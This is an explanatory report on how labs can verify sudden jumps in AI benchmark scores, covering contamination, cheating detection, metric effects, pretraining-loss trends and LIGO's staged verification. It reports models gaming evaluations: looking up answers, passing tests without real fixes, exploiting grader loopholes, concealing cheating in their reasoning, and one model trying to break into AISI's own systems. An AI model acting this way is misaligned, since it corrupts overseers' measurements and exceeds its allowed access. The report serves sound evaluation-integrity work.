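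To measure the difference in difficulty, the lab can use a second model of similar ability that was trained before the old questions became public. If this model scores 76% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones, the new set seems to be about 6 points harder, which leaves 12 points unexplained. The calculation now combines four scores, so the standard error is about 6.3 points, and the apparent 4-sigma effect shrinks to slightly under 2 sigma. The lab would need more questions to be confident. It may also struggle to find a suitable second model, since models from two years ago are usually much weaker. Having human experts answer a sample from both sets is slower but avoids this problem.

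Contamination doesn't prove that a jump is false. Suppose the previous checkpoint scored 65% on the old questions and 48% on the new ones, and the latest checkpoint scored 15 points higher on the old set and 14 points higher on the new one. Almost all of the gain then appears on the new questions too, even if both checkpoints had seen the old ones. The lab should run both checkpoints on the new set before it dismisses the gain.

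### Reading transcripts for cheating

People can find looked-up answers and grader gaming by reading transcripts, but there are often too many to read them all. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes an automated alternative. Several AI reviewers receive each transcript, the correct solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Each reviewer rates its confidence that cheating occurred from 1 to 10, and the tool flags cases with an average rating of at least 5. CAISI's staff then checked every case of apparently successful cheating.

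CAISI used the tool on transcripts from its past evaluations. NIST published the share of all transcripts in which cheating had produced a successful solution:

| Benchmark | What the model did | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without properly fixing the bug | 0.2% |
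| CVE-Bench (CAISI's private version) | Crashed the target without using the intended weakness | 4.8% |

CAISI concluded that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, although attempts were much more common. For example, every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded. The percentages are minimums, because the tool can miss cheating that nobody has thought to describe.

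An average across models can hide a larger effect on one of them. On SWE-bench Verified, all five cases of passing the tests without a proper fix came from one model, o4-mini. Those five cases, out of 498 tasks, could have raised its score by no more than 1 point, which is too little to explain a 15-point jump. On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same loopholes, and each extra success raised a model's score much more because there were only 15 tasks.

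NIST warns that reading a small sample of transcripts can easily miss rare cheating. If 0.2% of transcripts contain cheating, someone who reads 100 at random has an 82% chance of finding none. After a jump, it makes more sense to read every transcript from the tasks that the new checkpoint passed and the old one failed, since those tasks produced the gain.

CAISI's results are from 2025 and may not apply to newer models. More recently, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked had attempted to cheat on its hacking tests. One test was accidentally impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated.

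AISI also tested two shortcuts for detecting cheating and found both unreliable. Models didn't consistently admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI therefore reads transcripts manually before publishing any capability result.

### Scoring a test when the model has cheated

Finding the cheating still leaves the question of what score to report. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness, and the time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

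| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A lab that didn't check for cheating would have counted the cheating attempts as successes and seen an enormous jump. Counting them all as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmarks, including scores that OpenAI shared, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

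It is better, where possible, to close the loophole and run the task again. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic flagged 11 unintended solutions in the model's multi-agent run of BrowseComp. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got 8 right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also reran 11 questions for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got only 5 right. Cheating on a question is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could have answered it honestly. For a dangerous skill, the lab should assume the model could have succeeded without cheating until a rerun shows otherwise.

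### The limits of private benchmarks

Keeping a benchmark private makes it much harder for a model to memorise the questions, and OpenAI recommends that more organisations write private tests. But privacy does not fix a weak grader. In CAISI's review, the highest rate of successful cheating was on a version of CVE-Bench that CAISI had not made public.

Private material can also leak through a company's own data. CursorBench is an internal test of coding agents, and Epoch AI describes its tasks as taken from real sessions in Cursor, a programming tool. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI and accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's code in the training data. Cursor acknowledges in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench and that the exact effect is unclear. It left the score out of its announcement and removed the code from the data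 for future models.

Deleting the snapshot may not remove the whole advantage. Cursor also trained the model on trillions of tokens of data from its users' work, the same kind of material the benchmark's tasks come from. Such training may make the model better at real programming in Cursor, but a high CursorBench score would then be weaker evidence of how well it performs elsewhere.

Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments suggest that this effect can be substantial. They trained on duplicates of half of MuSR and kept the other half out of training, in effect as a private test set. The score on the unseen half rose by about 20 points. In a more realistic experiment, they mixed 500 duplicates into 10,000 training examples. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained on clean data.

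That second experiment may still exaggerate the problem. The team based the number of duplicates on MBPP, whose simple exercises have many near-copies in ordinary training data, and found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Duplicates of a single benchmark also made up 5% of the training mix, a large share. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the clean model got worse during training. The result is better read as evidence that a private test set can be compromised without leaking than as an estimate of how often this happens.

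There is little direct evidence about how well private benchmarks work in practice. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found that keeping the test data private had limited effect on saturation, the point at which the top models' scores are too close to tell apart. But only 4 of the 60 were private. Benchmarks can also saturate because models have mastered the tasks, so the finding is weak evidence about contamination.

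A private question set provides better evidence if its questions don't come from the same source as a public benchmark or the lab's training data. Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend reporting results on a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. If a jump appears on the private questions but not on the second benchmark, the lab should suspect that the model has learned the style of the test.

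## Telling a real gain in capability from an effect of the metric

Even on a sound test that the model has never seen, the scoring rule can make a steady improvement look sudden. A lab that has ruled out chance, faults and cheating must still work out whether the model's ability jumped or only its score did. Researchers have argued about this since 2022, when they noticed that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew.

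### The dispute over emergent abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of these cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. One example was simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost nothing right until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then accuracy rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 68 billion.

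Wei's team mentioned a possible explanation that involves no sudden change in the model. If a grader accepts only an exact match, a model can improve for a long time at the parts of an answer and still score zero. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo developed this idea in their reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the right one, the improvement became smooth. When they used more test problems, they found that small models that had seemed to score zero got a few right. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly, just by scoring them harshly.

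Later work suggests that harsh scoring explains many of the jumps but not all. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after only the first stage of training, on a large body of text. On some tests, including one of school mathematics, every model stayed near chance until its loss fell below a certain level. This happened even when the scoring gave partial credit.

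In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small models of several sizes, with many copies of each size that differed only in their random starting points. On some tasks each copy either learned the skill or didn't, with little in between, and the share of copies that learned it rose gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump, at a size that depended partly on luck. Labs are in this position with their largest models because they can't afford to train dozens of copies.

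### A 20-step answer

Suppose an answer needs 20 correct steps, and the model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability *p*²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right, out of 20 | Whole answer right | Length of task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 0.004% | 1.4 steps |
| 70% | 14 | 0.08% | 1.9 steps |
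| 80% | 16 | 1.2% | 3.1 steps |
| 90% | 18 | 12% | 6.6 steps |
| 95% | 19 | 36% | 13.5 steps |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% | 69 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 60% to 80% adds about one percentage point to the score. Raising it from 80% to 95% is a smaller gain in accuracy, but it lifts the score from about 1% to 36%, or from about 2 correct answers to about 72 on a 200-question benchmark.

A lab can check whether the metric made a gain look sudden by regrading stored answers from several checkpoints, scoring each step separately. If per-step accuracy has risen at its usual pace, the scoring rule explains why the gain looked sudden, and the lab could have predicted it. The lab should then use per-step accuracy to forecast the next gain, since the same rule will make that one look sudden too.

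The calculation assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Suppose a model still gets 80% of steps right at first but starts to catch and fix three quarters of its errors. Its final accuracy per step is then 95%, and its score rises from 1% to 36% just as before. In this case the model has acquired a new habit of checking its work. The final answers would look the same in both cases, so the lab has to check the transcripts for corrections.

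Step-by-step grading can also hide a sudden change. If a model always gets the first 19 steps of a 20-step task right and always fails the last, its per-step accuracy is 95% but it never completes the task. Learning the last step adds only 5 points to the per-step score but raises the whole-answer score from 0 to 100%. This matters for dangerous skills, where failing one difficult step may be the only thing preventing a model from producing a working attack.

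Real models also make errors that depend on one another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Akshit Sinha and colleagues, tested this by giving models the plan and all the facts for a long, simple task, so that they could fail only in carrying it out. Models made more mistakes when their context contained their earlier mistakes, and this was true of larger models too. Reasoning before each answer largely fixed the problem. A change that stops errors from causing more errors could therefore produce a large jump on long tasks and almost none on short ones.

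### Why the jump can matter in use

A jump that is an effect of the metric can still matter to users, because people often need the whole answer and may find 19 correct steps out of 20 useless. A user would need about 87 attempts on average to get one success at a 1.2% success rate, but only about three at 36%.

The difference is especially important when a user can tell at once whether an attempt worked, as with code that breaks into a computer. In ten attempts, the weaker model would succeed at least once 11% of the time, and the stronger one 99%. A lab deciding whether to restrict a model should therefore use the harsh score, because it is closer to what an attacker could do. The per-step score is better for forecasting.

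A benchmark may also leave out part of what users need. METR's *Notes*, a list of research updates, includes a March 2026 finding that roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests would not have been acceptable to the software's maintainers. In the 20-step example with 95% accuracy per step, if real use took ten further steps that the benchmark left out, the success rate would fall from 36% to 21%.

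### Uneven difficulty scales

Time horizons avoid some of these problems because they describe ability in units that people understand. But equal increases in the time a task takes people may not be equal increases in difficulty for an AI model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models to find out how human time relates to difficulty for models.

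METR's method assumes a straight-line relationship. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, a model's chance of success *P* follows

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

where α describes the model's ability and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of *t* at which *P* is one half, which is 2^(α/β). Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ *t* with a curve that they estimated from the data and that all the models share.

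The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so tasks that take a person 20 minutes were only slightly harder for AI models than tasks that take 3. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the curve were, hypothetically, a third as steep in one region as in the next, an improvement that doubled the horizon in the steeper region would multiply it by eight in the flatter one.

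Their method predicted held-out results better than the standard one did, which is a good reason to prefer it. However, it doesn't explain away recent progress. The leading models passed the flat region some time ago, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But METR has since added much longer tasks, and that part of the scale could also have flat regions. Before a lab treats a tripled horizon as a large advance, it should check how much harder the newly solved tasks were for earlier models.

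### Gains from reasoning and better elicitation

A new method of training or prompting may raise a score by drawing on knowledge the model already had. A jump can start in any of the three layers that Raschka (2026) describes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*: pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply what it knows.

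For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. This training may have given o3 a new ability, or it may have brought out one that GPT-4o's base model already had. If the ability was already there, someone with a copy of the older model might be able to bring it out as well.

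A lab can run both models with several output length limits to see how much of the difference in their scores depends on elicitation. The scores below are invented.

| Limit per task | Old model | New model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 38% | 41% | 3 points |
| 100,000 tokens | 40% | 48% | 8 points |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 41% | 56% | 15 points |

The new model does little better than the old one when time is short, but it improves much more when given extra time. A single test at the highest limit would have shown a 15-point jump but not where it came from. If the old model had instead scored 56% at the highest limit and the new one had scored 56% at the lowest, the advance would have been in reaching the same score in less time.

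### OpenAI's pretraining loss

To confirm a gain, a lab needs a second measure that is unlikely to share the first one's faults. Pretraining loss is attractive because it requires no harness, tools, grader or answer key. The lab runs the model on text it has not seen and records the probability it gave to each token before reading it. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities.

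On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), where he proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of probability, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a chance of 37%, GPT-4 40%, and the later model 47%. (These are geometric averages.)

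*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to loss data from 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Loss normally becomes harder to reduce as it gets lower, because each further reduction takes several times more computing power.

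Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so the earlier period was not really a steady decline. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. The exception to the flat loss was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, which had about the same loss as GPT-5.5. Some of the decline in 2026 therefore brought OpenAI's main models to a loss that the more expensive GPT-4.5 had already reached.

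### Could the break be a measurement effect?

OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of its own code, which it acknowledges is small. A small set makes each figure less certain, but every model was tested on the same text, so luck in the choice of text partly cancels out when the models are compared. Systematic error is a larger worry. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph might be an artefact, in part because newer models train on more code. That would make them better at predicting code in particular, and the graph would then overstate their general progress.

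Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence against Ord's explanation. Ivanov measured the loss of 19 openly available models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and his main conclusions were nearly the same whichever set he used. But OpenAI's code may be a special case, because OpenAI's newer models might have trained on other code from the company in the same style, which would help them more with this code than with ordinary code.

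Comparing models by average loss can also mislead if they use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI switched tokenizers with GPT-4o. Suppose one tokenizer divides a text into 1,000 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.90 on them, for a total of 900. If another tokenizer divides the same text into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the text equally well has an average loss of 1.00. That 0.10 increase is larger than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

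If OpenAI did not correct for the switch, and the new tokens were longer, the slow period would look slower than it was and the later acceleration would look larger. The switch could not have caused a break in February 2026 by itself, because it happened in 2024. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove the problem, and Ivanov made a similar adjustment.

Changes in training can also make a model's loss hard to compare with that of earlier models. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a company training a model to predict several tokens at once. In an extreme case, a very capable model that never wrote the letter Z would have an infinite loss, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero.

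In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten benchmarks instead of by loss on a fixed text, because the models had learned from different data. Better data had reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model design had reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If data matters this much at larger scales too, a new dataset could cause a sudden drop in loss. Some of that drop would be a real gain, and some might only reflect a closer match between the new data and the test text.

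### Delayed research or AI-assisted research

If most of the acceleration is real, its cause affects what a lab should expect next. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply its accumulated improvements and unused computing power in a few quick rounds. The pseudonymous gw doesn't claim this is definitely true but considers it the default explanation, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

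Alternatively, AI models may be speeding up the research. Better research takes time to affect a finished model, and dprkay (2026), in the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, guesses that the delay is three to six months for pretraining. A break in February 2026 would then reflect research done between about August and November 2025, when AI agents were much weaker than they are now. The backlog therefore seems a better explanation for the start of the acceleration, though AI assistance could have contributed more and more as the year went on.

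OpenAI's own forecast fits this reading. The company expects that an "avalanche" of pretraining advances, like the recent one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027. Pachocki apparently thinks AI's largest effect on pretraining is still to come, though this doesn't rule out a smaller effect already.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. The loss would take about five or six months to fall from 0.76 to that range at the recent rate, or about three years at the old rate. But even a correct forecast of the loss would not show which abilities will appear. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which point on OpenAI's graph.

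### Anthropic's loss and the missing break

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. One drawback of using loss to limit AI progress, in his view, is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because the companies use different texts and units.

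METR fitted its two lines only to OpenAI's data. Fitting the same lines to Anthropic's data would usefully test gw's backlog explanation, which depends on OpenAI's history. A break at both companies in the same few months would suggest a shared cause, such as AI assistance, while a break at OpenAI alone would favour gw's explanation.

If OpenAI's models had suddenly begun to improve seven times as fast, capability indices should have risen faster too, but Epoch AI's ECI and METR's MCI have no matching break. METR suggested in a research note on December 5 that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures one prediction at a time, while many benchmarks let a model reason at length. A model could therefore have a much lower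 loss than its predecessor but gain less from extra reasoning, so its index score might stay on the old trend. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its main reports.

A simpler explanation is that pretraining may have contributed little to the earlier growth of the indices. Suppose it accounted for a tenth of the yearly gain and other improvements for the rest. Making the pretraining part seven times as fast would then speed up total growth by only 60% (0.1 × 7 + 0.9 = 1.6). A change of that size would be easy to miss in less than a year of noisy scores from a handful of models. If pretraining had accounted for half of the gain, total growth should have quadrupled, and the lack of a break in the trend would be hard to explain.

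Ivanov found that the ECI score at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year among the 19 open models (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress came from something other than lower loss. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so pretraining's share of OpenAI's progress before 2026 was probably much smaller than half. That makes the missing break less surprising, though it does not show that METR's hypothesis is wrong.

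If loss fell when a benchmark score jumped, that is some evidence of a real gain. If loss did not change, the gain may still be real, as in the GPT-4o and o3 example, but the lab should look for its cause in later training or elicitation.

### Anthropic's capability index

The evidence from Anthropic concerns a capability index instead of loss. METR staff studied the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index, AECI, has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

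The confidence interval applies to one way of doing the analysis. With other reasonable choices, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the lowest of these would mean almost no acceleration. When it included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

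*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident Anthropic did not get this acceleration by increasing its training compute faster than before. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Readers can't fully check this judgement because Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind it.

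One of several alternative explanations, from nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic merely got its speed-up from reasoning training a year after OpenAI. The argument rests on a comparison between labs. The industry's acceleration in 2024 came mainly from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's later one is visible in public ECI scores. Each lab seems to have sped up once, by about a factor of two. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, we might expect the best scores to be rising at four times the original rate.

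This is a good argument against treating the 1.9 figure alone as proof that AI helped. But METR had access to interviews and internal records as well as the index, and different causes could produce changes of similar size at different labs.

Others question the shape of the trend. On LessWrong, dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways with the help of Claude Opus 5.5. One version, with a single jump when the Mythos models arrived and growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate afterward, fit the data quite well, although METR had argued against a jump with no change in slope. In another version, the slope changes ten weeks after an early Mythos model, and growth is then 1.69 times the earlier rate. These fits suggest that some of the 1.9 may come from one unusually strong model family.

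Some of the data points may also not be independent. Two of Anthropic's internal models have the same dates as public ones and score within 1.7 points of them, so each pair may be different checkpoints of the same model. dprkay also says the pattern could be noise, given the wide error bars. Hiring is another possible cause, since two of the 11 researchers METR quoted named it as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest.

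### How Epoch AI tested for acceleration

Two lines always fit past data at least as well as one because they can bend to follow it, and choosing the date of the bend after seeing the data makes the difference look even larger. In its 2026 study of eight candidate curves, Epoch AI addressed this by testing predictions. It fitted each curve to the earlier models only, predicted later scores, then added one more model and repeated the process. It compared the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months.

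Epoch AI also checked whether frequent releases could make progress look faster. If a company releases its improvements in smaller and more frequent steps, a line fitted to releases can steepen even though progress per month is the same. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with a score for every day, filling in the gaps between releases, and its main conclusions didn't change.

Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate for the three measures that showed an acceleration, because several different curves predicted the data almost equally well. It also could not isolate the cause, because models began to reason at length at about the same time as labs expanded reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power per question.

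The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics. Computers can easily check answers in these subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and progress elsewhere may have been slower. The fourth measure, which did not accelerate, uses a restrictive set-up that labs have not trained for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test for acceleration could easily have missed a change.

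The table compares the estimates of changes in speed. The first two rows come from a separate analysis by Epoch AI.

| Measure | Models | Start of faster growth | Speed relative to earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Best from any developer | April 2024 | 1.9 times |
| METR's time horizon | Best from any developer | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| AECI | Anthropic | October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI | February 2026 | 7.1 times |

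Counting these as four independent confirmations of one event would be a mistake. The dates span almost two years, and the two from 2024 probably reflect the arrival of reasoning models. ECI and AECI also rely on similar methods, so they may share the same faults. For example, people build new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and labs train models in response to benchmarks. Both could affect the shape of any index made from benchmarks. The factors are not comparable either, because halving a loss and adding points to an index are different kinds of progress.

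Some researchers doubt that a faster trend will last. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (February 2026) argues that an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, could also fit the data, and that adding reasoning to base models might have produced a temporary surge. The paper concedes that data alone are not enough to tell an S-shaped curve from an exponential one. The large gains since it was published show no sign of levelling off, although a second surge could postpone that.

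### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions, and some of the tests need only data that labs already have.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh scoring | Accuracy on individual steps rose smoothly | Regrade old and new answers step by step |
| Better elicitation | The older model improves a lot with the new methods | Run both models with the same tools and several token limits |
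| Error in measuring loss | The break shrinks on other texts | Measure all the models again on several fresh texts, per character |
| Backlog of research and scaling | Progress slows once the backlog runs out | Compare the dates of breaks at several labs |
| Late start of reasoning training | Each lab speeds up once, after it expands this training | Compare the dates with each lab's training records |
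| AI-assisted research | Progress stays fast or speeds up further, at several labs | Trace which improvements depended on AI |

Labs could remeasure the loss almost immediately. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset for this. It should include writing from several fields and code from organisations other than the labs. If the break in February 2026 remained about as sharp on all of this writing and code, an error in OpenAI's measurement would be unlikely to explain it.

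To find out what caused a real fall in loss, a lab could use Patel and Han's design. It would train small models with all four combinations of methods and data from before and after the break, using the same amount of computing power for each. If the old methods with the new data did nearly as well as the new methods with the new data, data would be the main cause. If all four did about equally well, the gain would have come mostly from scale. Some improvements work only in large models, so the lab would need to repeat the comparison at several sizes.

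This would still not show whether people or AI models had come up with the improvements. METR's *Notes* describes an attempt to sort human from AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Labs could similarly record, for each improvement in their own research, who proposed it, who tested it and how much longer the work would probably have taken without AI. Researchers should write these estimates down at the time, because they are unreliable after the fact, as Anthropic found when staff overstated Mythos Preview's research contributions. A stronger test would be to randomly assign some projects to use only older AI tools for a few weeks, though a lab racing its rivals may be unwilling to slow those projects down.

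Waiting will also help separate the explanations. If OpenAI's loss returned to its old rate of decline, it would be about 0.07 higher after six months than if the recent rate continued. That is nearly as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a few more models should be enough to show which rate is correct. A slowdown would support the backlog explanation. Continued rapid progress would count against a short-lived backlog, but before crediting AI with that progress, a lab would also have to show that it didn't come from adding computing power or hiring more researchers.

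## Verification in stages

Each check described so far tests one kind of explanation. A lab also has to decide who runs the checks, in what order, and what anyone may say in the meantime. LIGO faced the same decisions on September 14, 2015, when its two detectors recorded a gravitational wave, a ripple in space, for the first time. It announced the discovery 150 days later, on February 11, 2016.

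### LIGO's first day

LIGO and Virgo had approved a written procedure, *The Process for Claiming a First Detection*, only weeks before the signal. It sets out a preparation stage and four further steps: gather the first evidence, consolidate the case, have a committee challenge it, and put it to all the members. It also names the people responsible for each task and tells members to keep the case confidential.

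The gravitational-wave signal reached the detectors in Louisiana and Washington State seven milliseconds apart. Within three minutes, a program that looks for any short burst had flagged it. Seconds later, an automatic fault check labelled it a glitch, and the automatic alerts stopped. LIGO Magazine's *First detection!* (2016) explains that the check looked for disturbances in other data channels, but some of those channels were uncalibrated copies of the signal. Staff removed the label within two and a half hours. An AI lab could make a similar mistake with a filter that discards any run whose score is implausibly high.

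Marco Drago, a physicist in Germany who was among the first to see the signal, thought it was so strong that somebody must have planted it. A colleague phoned the Louisiana control room, where the operator said there were no injections. In Washington State, Mike Landry asked the local member of the blind injection team whether a blind injection phase was under way, then whether he had made an injection of any kind. The team member answered no to both questions. The procedure called for this check after the final vote, but Landry told colleagues the answer that morning to get the response moving.

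Staff then cancelled the next day's maintenance, froze the detectors' settings, and checked who had entered the buildings or logged in remotely. Two scientists had left the Louisiana site less than 20 minutes before the signal, after deciding to skip a last test that involved braking a car hard beside the detector. If they had kept working in the experimental halls, LIGO might have missed the signal or found it much harder to verify.

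### Six weeks of background data

LIGO still had to find out how often noise alone would produce such a match, which required more data recorded with the same settings. In *Characterization of transient noise in Advanced LIGO relevant to gravitational wave signal*, Abbott, Abbott and colleagues (2016) explain that collecting 16 days of usable data from both detectors took about six weeks because storms, earthquakes and human activity kept interrupting.

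The analysts shifted one detector's record in time relative to the other's by much more than 10 milliseconds, the longest a gravitational wave could take to travel between the sites, so any match in the shifted data had to be a coincidence. *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott, 2016) reports that about 10 million such shifts gave the equivalent of 608,000 years of noise, with no coincidence as strong as the real signal. The analysts divided this figure by three to allow for the look-elsewhere effect, because the search had sorted events into three classes. Noise would therefore produce a signal this strong less than once in 203,000 years, a significance of at least 5.1 sigma.

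A lab can run a similar test on stored answers. For each question, it randomly decides whether to swap the old and new checkpoints' results. After going through all the questions, it recalculates the gap between the two scores. Repeating this many times shows how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the real one.

Time shifts account only for noise that affects the two detectors independently. If a lightning strike or solar storm disturbed both at once, shifting the data would break up the match, so the noise estimate would miss the disturbance. LIGO therefore checked its environmental sensors separately and found that outside disturbances could explain at most 6% of the signal's strength. Swapping answers has the same limitation because it can't reveal whether a grader wrongly favours the new checkpoint.

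### Separate analyses and reviews

Several separately written programs searched the same data. One that made few assumptions about the signal's shape detected the signal at 4.6 sigma. Another compared the data with about 250,000 predicted signals from colliding black holes and neutron stars, and produced the 5.1 sigma figure. *GW150914* (2016) reports that a third program, which used similar predictions but estimated the noise differently, also confirmed the detection.

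The team first saw results from the slower, more thorough searches on October 5. LIGO and Virgo's *GW150914 Detection Case* (2015), dated October 16, set out the evidence and listed the unfinished work, including software reviews and a survey of electromagnetic disturbances that could have reached both sites. On October 22, the leaders presented the case to all members, and the next day they appointed a team to write the paper.

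A 15-member committee then looked for weaknesses in the case, a role its instructions described as "somewhat adversarial". It could request further checks, but the full membership decided whether to publish. *Report of the Detection Committee* (Whitcomb, 2016) gives the committee's unanimous verdict that the evidence was strong enough to claim a detection.

The report also describes several gaps. Two of the search programs gave different significances, 5.1 and 6.6 sigma, and the committee recommended using the more cautious figure. Some software reviews finished too late for the committee to assess. It also asked to delay the vote by two to four days so that members could discuss new material in the paper. It could not completely rule out tampering, because the computers controlling the detectors had not kept logs that would reveal unauthorised code. The committee still considered a hoax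 utterly implausible, since it would have required a conspiracy among trusted experts.

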